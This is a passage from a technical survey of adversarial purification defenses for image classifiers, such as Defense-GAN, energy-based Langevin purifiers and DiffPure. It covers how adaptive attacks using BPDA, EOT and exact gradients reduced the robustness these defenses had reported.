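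In the white-box tests, one classifier kept 98.8% accuracy under FGSM at 0.3 and 98.9% under the Carlini–Wagner attack, compared with 21.7% and 14.1% without the defense. Under the black-box substitute-network attack, with the same budget and settings, it kept only 91% to 93%. The other three classifiers showed the same pattern. When a black-box attack succeeds more often than a white-box attack, that is a warning sign of obfuscated gradients. Athalye and colleagues pointed to another sign, which was that the Carlini–Wagner attack fooled even the most vulnerable model only 30% of the time, although it had no limit on the size of its changes. They concluded that taking gradients through the unrolled search had broken the gradients.

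### Why the first attack on Defense-GAN only half succeeded

Athalye and colleagues first considered an ideal version of the defense, which always finds the nearest image on the generator's manifold. It would not change an image that the generator can produce, so the attacker can reparameterize and search for a code whose image is misclassified and close to the original:

$$\min_z \; \|G(z) - x\|_2^2 + c\,\ell\big(G(z)\big)$$

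The attack succeeded on every image, took less than a minute per image, and required on average 1.46 times the distortion needed to fool the undefended network. Even with ideal projection, the defended network would have 0% accuracy against this attack.

The same images did not fool the real Defense-GAN, because gradient descent from random starts usually doesn't recover the code $z$ that produced an image $G(z)$. It ends at some other code, and the classifier gets a slightly different picture. Athalye and colleagues then used BPDA to attack the real search and reduced accuracy to 55%. They limited the $\ell_2$ length of the perturbation to about 4.0 (0.0051 when divided by the number of pixels), which is a change of 0.14 to every pixel if spread evenly.

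The gap between 0% and 55% comes from the defense's failure to project images exactly. An ideal projector would have been the weaker defense here, contrary to the hypothesis that better projection gives better protection. The search error protected the remaining images by shifting them somewhat unpredictably, like the random transformations in earlier defenses. An attacker can counter that kind of error by averaging over it.

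Jalal, Ilyas and colleagues (2017), in *The Robust Manifold Defense*, did this in a later version of their paper. They looked for an image on the manifold that stays misclassified when it is shifted a little in any direction, so that the classifier would still be wrong if the search landed nearby:

$$\max_z \; \mathbb{E}_\tau\Big[M\Big(G(z) + \sigma\frac{\tau}{\|\tau\|_2}\Big)\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \frac{\|G(z)-x\|_2}{784} \le 0.0051$$

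Here $M$ is the margin by which the best wrong class beats the correct one, $\tau$ is random noise, and $\sigma$ sets the size of the shift. Each attack step averaged over 100 draws of the noise. With the defense settings used by Athalye and colleagues, 20,000 search steps and 20 starts, the attack left 3% accuracy. With the original 200 steps and ten starts, reconstructions varied more from run to run, so the attack used six larger values of $\sigma$ for each image and left 5%. If the choice among the six was made by running the defense, the attacker had several tries at a random system, and accuracy against a single try would be somewhat higher, though still far below the 55%.

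This attack is a special case of what Jalal and colleagues call the overpowered attack, in which the attacker chooses both the original and the altered image. It searches for two codes $z$ and $z'$ whose images are close together but get different labels. The allowed distance follows from the triangle inequality. Suppose a real image $x$ and its altered copy $x'$ are at most $\epsilon$ apart, and each lies within $\eta$ of its reconstruction. Then

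$$\|G(z)-G(z')\| \le \|G(z)-x\| + \|x-x'\| + \|x'-G(z')\| \le 2\eta + \epsilon$$

A defense that rejects every input further than $\eta$ from its reconstruction can therefore change its answer only if such a pair exists, however badly its own search works. Such pairs are easy to find. On CelebA, a dataset of celebrity faces, 93% of the optimized pairs met the distance limit, and a gender classifier gave the two faces different labels in 57% of these. None of the pairs fooled the complete defense, again because of errors in the projection.

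Jalal and colleagues also used the pairs to adversarially train an MNIST classifier. Under a 40-step PGD attack with an $\ell_2$ budget of 1.5, it was 96.3% accurate, compared with 91.9% for TRADES, the best earlier training method they tested. At a budget of 2.5, the accuracies were 95.2% and 69.6%. The gain may be smaller than it looks, because it is suspicious that accuracy hardly fell when the budget grew by two thirds, and they reported no attack other than PGD on this classifier.

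### A denoiser guided by the classifier

The three defenses so far learned only from clean images. *Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser* (Liao, Liang and colleagues, 2017) instead trained networks on pairs of clean and attacked ImageNet images. Its first denoisers minimized the pixel difference between the cleaned image $\hat{x}$ and the original $x$. The U-Net, a network with shortcuts that preserve fine detail, removed more pixel noise than a plain autoencoder but protected the classifier much less.

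| Preprocessor | Pixel error at 4/255 | Clean accuracy (%) | Accuracy at 4/255 (%) | Accuracy at 16/255 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.018 | 76.7 | 14.5 | 14.4 |
| Autoencoder, pixel loss | 0.036 | 58.3 | 51.4 | 36.7 |
| U-Net, pixel loss | 0.014 | 75.3 | 20.0 | 13.8 |
| U-Net, guided by class scores | not reported | 76.2 | 75.2 | 69.2 |

Liao and colleagues traced the remaining perturbation through the classifier and found that it grew from layer to layer. By the last layers it was nearly as large as if nobody had cleaned the picture. They therefore replaced the pixel loss with the difference between the classifier's internal responses,

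$$\|f_l(\hat{x}) - f_l(x)\|_1$$

where $f_l$ is the output of a late layer $l$. In the last row of the table, $f_l$ is the raw class scores. This guided denoiser needed only 30,000 clean training images, and it also protected a second classifier that had played no part in its training. A version guided by an earlier layer won the 2017 competition in which Xie and colleagues' random resizing came second, with a score of 0.953 to their 0.924.

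The guided denoiser's outputs had more pixel noise than the attacked pictures, so they were no closer to the originals. Liao and colleagues describe the denoiser as an "anti-adversarial transformer" that partly removes the perturbation and partly adds a helpful one. Its success against attackers unaware of the defense is therefore weak support for the manifold hypothesis.

Liao and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that the attacks they call white-box were oblivious, meaning that the attacker didn't know about the denoiser and so didn't use its gradients. In *On the Robustness of the CVPR 2018 White-Box Adversarial Example Defenses*, Athalye and Carlini (2018) ran ordinary PGD through the denoiser and classifier together. With perturbations of up to 4/255, accuracy fell to 0%, and the attack produced the class they chose 100% of the time. They needed neither BPDA nor EOT because the denoiser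 is differentiable and has no randomness.

### Adversarial examples on the manifold

The manifold hypothesis combines two claims, and the evidence supports only the first, which is that ordinary adversarial examples lie off the manifold. The PixelCNN probabilities support this, and *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (2018) reached the same conclusion by comparing unconstrained attacks with attacks restricted to the manifold. Attacks normally end up off the manifold because most directions lead off it. The second claim is that a classifier can be trusted once its input is back on the manifold. On-manifold adversarial examples refute this for the classifiers tested. Athalye and colleagues found one for every MNIST image they attacked, and *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* also constructed them from a learned approximation of the manifold.

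Exact projection restricts the attacker. Suppose $x$ is on the manifold and the attacker moves it by at most $\epsilon$ to $x'$. Because $x$ is a manifold point within $\epsilon$ of $x'$, the manifold point nearest to $x'$ is also within $\epsilon$ of $x'$, and so within $2\epsilon$ of $x$. The classifier therefore only has to be right on manifold images within $2\epsilon$ of $x$, a far smaller set than all images within $\epsilon$ of $x$. For the MNIST classifier of Athalye and colleagues, however, staying on the manifold raised the distortion an attack needed by only 46%.

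The same restriction might help more with a better classifier. *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* argues that robustness on the manifold is essentially generalization, the ability to label new images correctly. An on-manifold adversarial example is then an ordinary test error found by deliberate search, and training on such examples should also improve accuracy. Purification could therefore still work with an accurate projector in front of a classifier that makes very few mistakes on natural images. But average test accuracy is a poor guide to whether it will. The MNIST classifier was 99.3% accurate on test images and still had a misclassified image on the generator's manifold near every image attacked.

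The evidence also depends on how well a generator represents real images. A GAN can produce unrealistic pictures, and a classifier's error on one of them does not show that it fails on natural images. Some on-manifold examples may also have no clear correct label. The CelebA pairs often differed in small but meaningful ways, such as facial hair or the width of the eyes, and many of the faces had features of both classes. A generator that misses part of the real distribution also damages clean images, even without an attack. *Defense-GAN* reported results for digits, clothing and faces but not for CIFAR-10. Its failure therefore does not show how a projector would perform with a model that covers varied photographs well, such as the diffusion models in later purifiers.

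## Purification with energy-based and score-based models

PixelDefend and Defense-GAN each searched for one best replacement for the input. A purifier can instead move the input in small steps towards more probable images, which requires only the direction that increases an image's probability. Energy-based models and score networks both provide this direction. Purifiers built on them reached 55% to 70% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 in their designers' tests, but much less once attackers differentiated through the purification steps.

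An energy-based model is a network $U$ that turns an image into a single number, its energy. Likely images have low energy and unlikely ones have high energy:

$$p(x) = \frac{e^{-U(x)}}{Z}$$

The constant $Z$ is the total of $e^{-U}$ over all possible images, which nobody can compute. But $Z$ is the same for every image, so it drops out of the gradient of the log probability:

$$\nabla_x \log p(x) = -\nabla_x U(x)$$

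This gradient is the score, and it points in the direction that increases the image's probability fastest. With an energy-based model, the purifier gets the score by differentiating $U$, whereas a score network outputs it directly.

### Langevin dynamics

Following the score alone would take an image to a nearby peak of probability. Langevin dynamics also adds fresh noise at every step:

$$X_{k+1} = X_k - \frac{\tau^2}{2}\nabla_x U(X_k) + \tau Z_k$$

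Here $Z_k$ is Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1 for each pixel value, and $\tau$ sets the step size. After enough small steps, the result is a random draw from the model's distribution, regardless of the starting image. This removes any adversarial perturbation, but it also removes the original content, so an image of a dog may become an image of a truck.

A purifier therefore has to stop after the perturbation fades but before the class changes. Hill, Mitchell and Zhu (2020), in *Stochastic Security*, rely on metastability. Images of one kind share a region of low energy surrounded by higher energy, and an image being purified moves around within such a region for many steps before leaving it. During that time, the perturbation can fade while the class stays the same.

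Hill and colleagues used 1,500 steps with $\tau = 0.01$. Without the energy gradient, the noise would build up to a standard deviation of $0.01\sqrt{1500} \approx 0.39$ per pixel value, about twelve times an attack budget of 8/255. The gradient keeps the image from becoming pure noise by repeatedly moving it back towards realistic images.

### From ten steps to 1,500

*Implicit Generation and Modeling with Energy-Based Models* (Du and Mordatch, 2019) reported the first tests of purification with an energy-based model. The model gave each CIFAR-10 class its own energy function and chose the class with the lowest energy. Before classifying an image, Du and Mordatch ran only ten Langevin steps and kept the result within 0.03 of the input. The model withstood large perturbations better than the adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues, but it was only 49.6% accurate on clean images.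 PGD attacks were less effective when they accounted for the sampling than when they ignored it, which suggests that the gradients through the sampling were poor.

In *Your Classifier is Secretly an Energy Based Model*, Grathwohl, Duvenaud and colleagues (2019) reinterpreted an ordinary classifier as an energy-based model of the joint distribution of images and labels. Training the classifier this way improved its robustness and also let it generate images.

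Hill and colleagues compared both models with their own on CIFAR-10. The attack was PGD on the classifier alone, at 8/255.

| Accuracy (%) | Classifier alone, no attack | Classifier alone, attack | 10 steps, attack | 1,500 steps, attack | 1,500 steps, no attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Du and Mordatch | 47.1 | 32.2 | 36.7 | 37.5 | 48.7 |
| Grathwohl and colleagues | 92.8 | 9.3 | 12.6 | 23.8 | 75.5 |
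| Hill and colleagues | 95.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 78.9 | 84.1 |

Ten steps hardly helped any of the models. Long runs helped only the third model, which Hill and colleagues attribute to its training. Energy-based models usually learn to produce realistic images after a short run, but longer runs drift towards oversaturated images that a classifier cannot label. Hill and colleagues trained in two phases, first with a fast optimizer and then with plain gradient descent at a low learning rate, until short and long runs gave similar images. They also think the 0.03 limit in Du and Mordatch's purifier preserved part of the perturbation, however many steps it ran.

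Because the purifier is random, Hill and colleagues averaged the classifier's raw class scores over 150 purifications of each input. When they averaged only about ten, the labels of some images changed from one average to the next, but averaging 150 consistently gave those images the correct label. With the smaller average, an evaluator could mistake an unlucky draw for a successful attack.

Hill and colleagues' main attack on their defense combined BPDA, which treated the 1,500 purification steps as the identity when computing gradients, with EOT over 15 purifications. With 50 attack steps and five restarts, one pass through the CIFAR-10 test set took two and a half days on four graphics cards. The defended classifier had seen no adversarial examples in training, yet its accuracy under attack was 54.9%, compared with 45.8% for the network of Mądry and colleagues. Hill and colleagues described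 protecting such a classifier without retraining it as "a long-standing open problem that this work resolves".

They measured how fast two nearly identical images drift apart during purification and found that the process was just inside the chaotic range, where tiny differences grow exponentially. They argued that this protects against BPDA because "informative attack gradients cannot be generated through chaotic transformation". This argument gave grounds for doubt because it describes an obfuscated gradient, which doesn't make adversarial examples any rarer.

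### A score network and ten steps

Yoon, Hwang and Lee (2021), in *Adversarial Purification with Score-based Generative Models*, replaced the long random walk with a short denoising process. They trained a score network $s_\theta$ by denoising score matching, which adds Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ to a clean image $x$ and minimizes

$$\big\|\tilde{x} + \sigma^2 s_\theta(\tilde{x}) - x\big\|^2$$

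where $\tilde{x}$ is the noisy image. The network learns which way to move a noisy image to recover the clean one. Yoon and colleagues expected this to suit purification better than learning an energy, because a model can estimate energies fairly well and still have inaccurate gradients, and the purifier uses only the gradients.

Adaptive Denoising Purification (ADP) first adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.25, about eight times the attacker's budget of 8/255. The noise masks the perturbation and makes the input resemble the images the score network was trained on. ADP then takes ten steps along the score without adding more noise, and averages the classifier's probabilities over ten such runs. Without noise, the steps can stall where the learned score is zero. *PurSAMERE* (2026) points out that this can happen at a saddle point of the density or where the network is wrong.

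ADP's accuracy was 86.1% on clean images and 69.7% under BPDA with EOT over 15 draws. The attack had not reached full strength, because more draws lowered accuracy further. In 40-step attacks, accuracy was 76.5% with one draw, 70.0% with 15 and 67.6% with 50. Without the initial noise, ADP also showed a symptom of obfuscated gradients, with 76.9% accuracy under BPDA but only 47.6% under SPSA, a black-box attack that estimates gradients from queries. Yoon and colleagues treated this as a reason to add the noise, which raised accuracy under SPSA to 80.8%. However, noise also hampers query-based attacks, so the symptom could disappear while the underlying weakness remained.

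Shi, Holtz and Mishne (2021) built a purifier that needs no generative model, in *Online Adversarial Purification based on Self-Supervised Learning*. One version changes the image until the classifier $f$ gives similar outputs for two randomly altered copies of it, $a_1(x)$ and $a_2(x)$, by minimizing

$$\|f(a_1(x)) - f(a_2(x))\|_2$$

The idea is that natural images should get consistent answers, unlike attacked ones. The purifier tries eleven limits on the size of the change to the image, taking five gradient steps under each, and keeps the result with the lowest loss. On CIFAR-10, a small network with this purifier was 51.0% accurate on FGSM examples made to attack the classifier alone. In the original tests, one-step FGSM often reduced accuracy more than PGD did, which is another symptom of obfuscated gradients.

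### Why evaluators approximated the gradient

Standard software differentiates through a purifier by keeping the intermediate results of every step until the backward pass, so memory use grows in proportion to the number of steps. In *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022) say this is why the ADP and self-supervised purifier papers used black-box attacks or approximate gradients. When Du, Hill and Cai later attacked a single CIFAR-10 image on a graphics card with 16 gigabytes of memory, ordinary differentiation could handle at most 150 steps, too few for the 1,500-step purifier.

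The earliest tests used gradients through the whole process, because its ten steps fit in memory. According to Hill and colleagues, Du and Mordatch attacked their models this way, as did Grathwohl and colleagues. Yet plain PGD on the classifier alone did as much damage or far more, so the full gradient did not guarantee a strong attack.

BPDA avoids the memory problem, but the identity may be a poor approximation to the derivative of a long purification. Even when the purified image is close to the input, so that $g(x) \approx x$, the derivative of $g$ can be very different from the identity. A good purifier shrinks changes that make an image less natural and lets others through. The identity treats all changes alike, so an attack based on it probably uses much of its perturbation budget on changes that the purifier then removes.

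Attacking ADP did not require the approximation. Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*, observed that ADP consists only of ordinary passes through two networks, which an attacker can differentiate directly. They reduced its accuracy to 33.7% with ten steps of APGD, AutoAttack's version of PGD, averaging 200 draws at each step.

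Lee and Kim (2023) got nearly the same result in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*. ADP was 66.91% accurate under BPDA but only 33.48% accurate under PGD with direct gradients and EOT. Its accuracy under AutoAttack was 59.53%, so an evaluator who relied on that standard benchmark would have missed most of the weakness.

### The energy-based defense under exact gradients

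The 1,500-step purifier did not get a comparable test until 2026, when Du, Hill and Cai published *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations*. They saved memory by checkpointing, which stores the image after each step and recomputes the rest when needed. Hill was also first author on the original defense paper.

Memory was not the only obstacle. Each Langevin step already contains the gradient of $U$, so differentiating the step requires second derivatives:

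$$\frac{\partial X_{k+1}}{\partial X_k} = I - \frac{\tau^2}{2}\nabla_x^2 U(X_k)$$

The original network used Leaky ReLU, an activation function made of two straight lines that meet at zero. Its second derivative is zero everywhere except at the bend, so the second term is zero. The derivative of each step is therefore the identity $I$, and so is the product over 1,500 steps. For this network, the exact gradient is the same as the BPDA gradient and contains no information about how the energy changes the image.

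As with rounding, the derivative does not capture the jumps through which the purifier acts. Here, the energy gradient jumps whenever the input to a unit in the network crosses a point where the unit's activation function changes slope abruptly.

Du and colleagues retrained the model with the same structure but a slightly smoothed activation function, so that second derivatives existed. They attacked 510 CIFAR-10 images with perturbations of up to 8/255, using 100 attack steps and 20 draws per step, and averaged over 50 purifications to get the final label.

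| Energy-based model | Attack | Accuracy, no attack (%) | Accuracy under attack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, as first reported | BPDA | 84.12 | 54.90 |
| Original, checked again | BPDA | 81.12 | 53.50 |
| Retrained, smooth activations | BPDA | 84.51 | 49.80 |
| Retrained, smooth activations | Exact gradient | 84.51 | 6.08 |

The 6.08% and the original 54.90%, which Du and colleagues compare, come from different networks. The last two rows allow a fair comparison because only the gradient changed, and accuracy still drops by about 44 percentage points. Under an $\ell_2$ budget of 0.5, accuracy on the smooth model fell from 73.1% with BPDA to 41.8% with exact gradients, so the purifier kept some measured robustness in that setting.

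Nobody has brought the original network down to 6%. The check on it used BPDA and roughly confirmed the old figure. Du and colleagues leave defenses with non-smooth activations to future work. Still, the two networks have the same structure and score similarly on clean images and under BPDA, so the original probably has nearly as many adversarial examples as the smooth one, but attacks that use its gradients fail to find them. An attacker could test this by purifying with the original network and taking the gradients from the smooth one, much as Räber and colleagues used a trained surrogate against neural codecs.

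### Nine defenses that optimize at test time

Croce and colleagues re-evaluated ADP and eight other defenses, all of which run some iterative computation for each new input. Seven of the nine purify the input, and two adjust the classifier's internal state. The table shows six of the purifiers on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. The slowdown is relative to running the classifier alone.

| What the purifier uses to change the image | Slowdown | Reported accuracy (%) | Re-evaluated accuracy (%) | Classifier alone (%) |
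|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned score (ADP) | 176× | 69.7 | 33.7 | 0.0 |
| Agreement between two altered copies | 518× | 51.0 | 3.7 | 0.0 |
| A detector's estimate that the image is adversarial | 40× | 52.7 | 43.8 | 49.3 |
| Consistency with a learned image representation | 407× | 63.8 | 58.4 | 59.4 |
| The classifier's loss summed over all classes | 46× | 65.7 | 61.0 | 63.0 |
| The classifier's confidence in its own answer | 8× | 79.2 | 66.6 | 66.6 |

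The last four purifiers preprocessed inputs for adversarially trained classifiers, and none improved on the classifier alone. Gaps of one or two points could be due to chance, but the detector-based purifier did more than five points worse.

The purifier in the last row shows how a defense can seem to help without correcting any errors. It takes the classifier's predicted label and changes the image to make the classifier more confident in that label. Apart from rare numerical errors, the label stays the same, so an image that fools the classifier also fools the defended system. Reported accuracy was still well above the classifier's own, because near-total confidence flattens the loss and gives attacks that depend on gradients or class scores no useful signal. Croce and colleagues used the RayS attack, which uses only the final label, and measured 66.6% accuracy both with and without the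 purifier.

Attacking the self-supervised purifier required a better version of BPDA. Croce and colleagues averaged the gradients at all the intermediate images instead of using only the gradient at the final purified image, which pushes the whole purification path towards a wrong label. After 1,000 steps of this attack, accuracy was 3.7%.

Some results were inflated because AutoAttack, by default, returns the original image when it fails to fool a model. Several designers ran it on a robust classifier and tested their defense on the output, so most of their "adversarial" images were clean. The purifier based on a learned representation had an accuracy of 67.0% on AutoAttack's output and 63.9% on images from an attack that always returned its strongest attempt. Neither attack took the purifier into account.

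ADP was the only one of the six purifiers that made its classifier much more robust, raising accuracy under attack from zero to about a third. But the adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues was more accurate under attack at the same perturbation budget, and it needs only one pass per image.

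## DiffPure: adding noise and removing it with a diffusion model

ADP, Yoon and colleagues' purifier, added noise to an image and removed it in ten steps using a learned score. DiffPure, published by Nie and colleagues in 2022, does much the same with a diffusion model, a network that learns to remove noise of any strength. In their tests, it was 70.64% accurate on CIFAR-10 under attack, beating the best adversarially trained networks they compared it with. Many later purifiers follow its design.

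### How a diffusion model works

Turning an image into noise is easy, and a diffusion model learns to do the reverse. Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, used 1,000 noising steps. Each step shrinks the image slightly and adds a little Gaussian noise $z_t$:

$$x_t = \sqrt{1-\beta_t}\;x_{t-1} + \sqrt{\beta_t}\;z_t$$

The noise variance $\beta_t$ rises from 0.0001 at the first step to 0.02 at the last. A sum of Gaussian noises is itself Gaussian, so one formula jumps from the clean image $x_0$ to any step:

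$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\;x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\;\epsilon, \qquad \bar\alpha_t = \prod_{s=1}^{t}(1-\beta_s)$$

Since $\bar\alpha_t$ falls from almost 1 to almost 0, $x_1$ looks like the original and $x_{1000}$ is practically pure noise.

Going back requires a network $\epsilon_\theta$, which receives the noisy image and the step number and predicts the noise. For training, the computer picks a clean image, a random step and random noise $\epsilon$, and minimizes $\|\epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(x_t, t)\|^2$. To generate a new image, it starts from pure noise and repeats

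$$x_{t-1} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1-\beta_t}}\Big(x_t - \frac{\beta_t}{\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}}\,\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)\Big) + \sigma_t z$$

for $t$ from 1,000 down to 1. Each step subtracts a small part of the predicted noise and adds a little fresh noise of standard deviation $\sigma_t$. The result therefore differs from run to run, even from the same starting point.

Dividing the negated predicted noise, $-\epsilon_\theta$, by $\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}$ gives the score of the noisy image, so a diffusion model is a single score network for all noise levels. Ho and colleagues point out that generating an image with it resembles Langevin dynamics.

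Song, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2020), in *Score-Based Generative Modeling through Stochastic Differential Equations*, let the steps become infinitely small. Noising then follows a stochastic differential equation (SDE), which describes something that drifts steadily and also jitters at random:

$$dx = -\tfrac{1}{2}\beta(t)\,x\,dt + \sqrt{\beta(t)}\,dw$$

Time $t$ now runs from 0 to 1, and $dw$ is a tiny random increment. A second equation, solved from later to earlier times, undoes the noising:

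$$dx = \Big[-\tfrac{1}{2}\beta(t)\,x - \beta(t)\,\nabla_x \log p_t(x)\Big]dt + \sqrt{\beta(t)}\,d\bar w$$

Here $p_t$ is the distribution of images noised to time $t$. The only unknown is its score $\nabla_x \log p_t$, which the network estimates.

### The DiffPure algorithm

Generation starts from pure noise at $t=1$. DiffPure starts partway, at a time $t^*$ when the main content of the image is still there:

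1. Noise the input $x_a$ to time $t^*$ in a single jump, $x(t^*) = \sqrt{\alpha(t^*)}\,x_a + \sqrt{1-\alpha(t^*)}\,\epsilon$, where $\alpha(t) = e^{-\int_0^t \beta(s)\,ds}$.
2. Solve the reverse equation from $t^*$ back to 0 in steps of 0.001, which makes 100 steps for $t^*=0.1$.
3. Give the resulting image to the classifier.

Nie and colleagues used existing diffusion models for CIFAR-10, ImageNet and CelebA-HQ, a set of high-resolution celebrity faces, so they did not need to train a purifier. They attributed the weakness of earlier purifiers to a lack of suitable randomness and to the generative models used, since GANs may miss part of the data and energy-based models produce poor images. Blau and colleagues developed a very similar method at the same time, according to *Diffusion models meet image counter-forensics* (2023).

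The main practical drawback is that DiffPure is slow. On one graphics card, classifying a CIFAR-10 image took 0.055 seconds without DiffPure and 10.56 seconds with it, 190 times as long. Nie and colleagues conclude that the method is unsuitable for real-time use.

### How much noise the purifier adds

For CIFAR-10, $\beta(t)$ rises in a straight line from 0.1 to 20. At $t^*=0.1$ this gives

$$\int_0^{0.1}(0.1 + 19.9\,s)\,ds = 0.1095, \qquad \alpha(0.1) = e^{-0.1095} \approx 0.896$$

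The noise then has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{1-0.896} \approx 0.322$, while the image's pixel values are multiplied by $\sqrt{0.896} \approx 0.947$, so the noise's standard deviation relative to the image is 0.34. These models use pixel values from −1 to 1, a range twice as wide as the usual 0 to 1, so on the usual scale the standard deviation is about 0.17, or 43 of 256 levels. An attack with a budget of 8/255 changes each value by at most 0.031, less than a fifth of the noise's standard deviation.

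The perturbation is indistinguishable from the noise at a single pixel but detectable over the whole image. If the attacker changes all 3,072 values by 0.031, the perturbation has a Euclidean length of $0.031\sqrt{3072} \approx 1.74$. Gaussian noise has the same standard deviation in every direction, so its standard deviation along the perturbation is still only 0.17. The attack therefore shifts the noisy image by about ten standard deviations in that direction, and anyone who knew the pattern could detect it almost without fail. The same effect underlies Goodfellow and colleagues' linear model.

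Reducing the shift to one standard deviation would take a $t^*$ of about 0.5. The noise would then have a standard deviation of 1.7 and leave little of a 32 by 32 pixel photograph recognizable. So at $t^*=0.1$ the noise does not erase the perturbation, and its removal depends on the reverse process, which may remove the perturbation because it looks unlike anything in natural images. An attacker who knows the purifier can look for a pattern that the reverse process keeps.

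### What the two theorems prove

Nie and colleagues support the design with two theorems. The first compares the distribution of clean images noised to time $t$, $p_t$, with the distribution of attacked images noised to the same time, $q_t$. It uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{KL}$, a measure of the difference between two distributions that is zero only if they are identical:

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial t} D_{KL}(p_t \| q_t) = -\tfrac{1}{2}\beta(t)\,D_F(p_t \| q_t) \le 0$$

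$D_F$ is the average squared difference between the two scores, so it cannot be negative. As noise builds up, the clean and attacked distributions keep getting closer.

The theorem also applies to photographs of cats and photographs of dogs. *LoRID* (Zollicoffer, Vu and colleagues, 2024) proves a step-by-step version for any two starting distributions. Noise removes the differences between classes as well as those between clean and attacked images, and the theorem does not guarantee that the attack disappears first. The hope is that it does, because perturbations are small local structures and class labels depend on larger ones.

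The second theorem limits how far the purified image $\hat x(0)$ can end up from the clean image $x$. If the score never exceeds a length of $C_s/2$, then with probability at least $1-\delta$

$$\|\hat x(0) - x\| \;\le\; C_\delta\sqrt{\frac{1}{\alpha(t^*)}-1} \;+\; \frac{C_s}{2}\int_0^{t^*}\beta(s)\,ds \;+\; \|\epsilon_a\|$$

where $\epsilon_a$ is the adversarial perturbation and $C_\delta$ grows with the number of pixel values. The first term comes from the random noise, and the second from the movement along the score. Both are zero at $t^*=0$ and increase from there. Taken together, the theorems suggest a trade-off, with enough noise to wash out the attack but not so much that the image changes beyond recognition.

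However, the upper bound in the second theorem never falls below $\|\epsilon_a\|$, the distance before purification, and is smallest when the defender does nothing. It therefore cannot show that purification brings an image closer to the original. Later studies tested directly whether it does. The bound is also very loose. For CIFAR-10 at $t^*=0.1$, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, the noise term alone is more than 13, while the attack moves the image by at most 1.74.

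Zollicoffer and colleagues show that, averaged over clean images, the purified image must differ from the original by at least the error of the best possible denoiser at that noise level, minus the size of the perturbation. More noise makes denoising harder, so beyond some point damage to the image is unavoidable.

None of these results involves the classifier. The first theorem compares whole distributions, which can be close on average while particular images still get the wrong label. It covers images from an attacker who knows the defense, but it shows only that the gap between the distributions shrinks, and the gap may still be large at the chosen $t^*$ for such an attacker. If a single image and its attacked copy were almost indistinguishable after noising, the attack would fail because both would go through the same reverse process. DiffPure's setting is far from that point, as the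 ten standard deviations calculated above show.

### Choosing $t^*$

The theorems do not give a value for $t^*$, so Nie and colleagues chose it by experiment. On CIFAR-10, clean accuracy fell steadily as $t^*$ grew, while accuracy under attack first rose and then fell. Their main tests used 0.1 for $\ell_\infty$ attacks on CIFAR-10, 0.075 for $\ell_2$ attacks and 0.15 for ImageNet. (One passage of the paper swaps the two CIFAR-10 values.) For faces they used 0.4 and 0.5. Under the same schedule, the noise at these values has a standard deviation between 1.0 and 1.7, more than the whole range of pixel values. A network could still recognize glasses because large features cover many pixels in a high-resolution picture.

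Lee and Kim point out that there is generally no proper way to validate a purifier's settings, because the diffusion model is trained without adversarial examples. The value of $t^*$ that works best against one attack may not be the best against a stronger one.

### The original evaluation

Storing every reverse step would take too much memory, so Nie and colleagues computed gradients with the adjoint method. After purification, this method solves another SDE that retraces the path from the purified image back to the noisy one, regenerating the intermediate images and computing the gradient along the way. Memory use therefore stays constant, but the accuracy of the gradient depends on the numerical solver.

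They ran both the standard version of AutoAttack and the version for random defenses, averaging gradients over 20 draws, and reported the lower accuracy. Because the attacks were slow, they measured robust accuracy on 512 random test images and clean accuracy on the whole test set. The standard error with 512 images is about two percentage points. They tested most rival methods on the same 512 images, and the results were usually within 1.5 points of those for the full test set.

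The table compares DiffPure with the most robust adversarially trained network of the same type that used no extra training data. DeiT-S is a vision transformer, unlike the other networks. Nie and colleagues took its robust accuracy after adversarial training from Bai and colleagues (2021).

| Dataset and budget | Classifier | DiffPure, no attack (%) | DiffPure, AutoAttack (%) | Adversarial training, no attack (%) | Adversarial training, AutoAttack (%) |
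|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, $\ell_\infty$ 8/255 | WideResNet-28-10 | 89.02 | 70.64 | 87.50 | 65.24 |
| CIFAR-10, $\ell_2$ 0.5 | WideResNet-28-10 | 91.03 | 78.58 | 91.79 | 78.32 |
| ImageNet, $\ell_\infty$ 4/255 | ResNet-50 | 67.79 | 40.93 | 64.02 | 37.89 |
| ImageNet, $\ell_\infty$ 4/255 | WideResNet-50-2 | 71.16 | 44.39 | 68.46 | 39.25 |
| ImageNet, $\ell_\infty$ 4/255 | DeiT-S | 73.63 | 43.18 | 66.50 | 35.50 |

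DiffPure leads clearly under the $\ell_\infty$ attack on CIFAR-10, but its lead under the $\ell_2$ attack is far smaller than the sampling error. The 3-point lead with ResNet-50 on ImageNet is also uncertain.

DiffPure's advantage over adversarial training was much larger for attacks that the network had not trained against. With a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, adversarial training on $\ell_\infty$ attacks gave 49.0% accuracy under those attacks, 19.2% under $\ell_2$ attacks with a budget of 1, and 4.8% under StAdv, which shifts pixels slightly instead of changing their values. DiffPure scored 70.0%, 70.9% and 55.0%, respectively. The main promise of purification was a defense that does not require guessing the attack in advance.

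Other results in the paper already showed how much measured robustness depends on the attack. On CIFAR-10 at $t^*=0.1$, DiffPure was 81.40% accurate under BPDA with EOT, the test that Hill and colleagues and Yoon and colleagues had used. That was almost 11 points higher than under AutoAttack. For faces, the paper reports only results under BPDA. At a budget of 16/255, accuracy at recognizing glasses was 90.63% with DiffPure and 75.00% with the best GAN-based purifier. For smiles, the figures were 59.12% and 40.40%. AutoAttack would probably have lowered these figures too.

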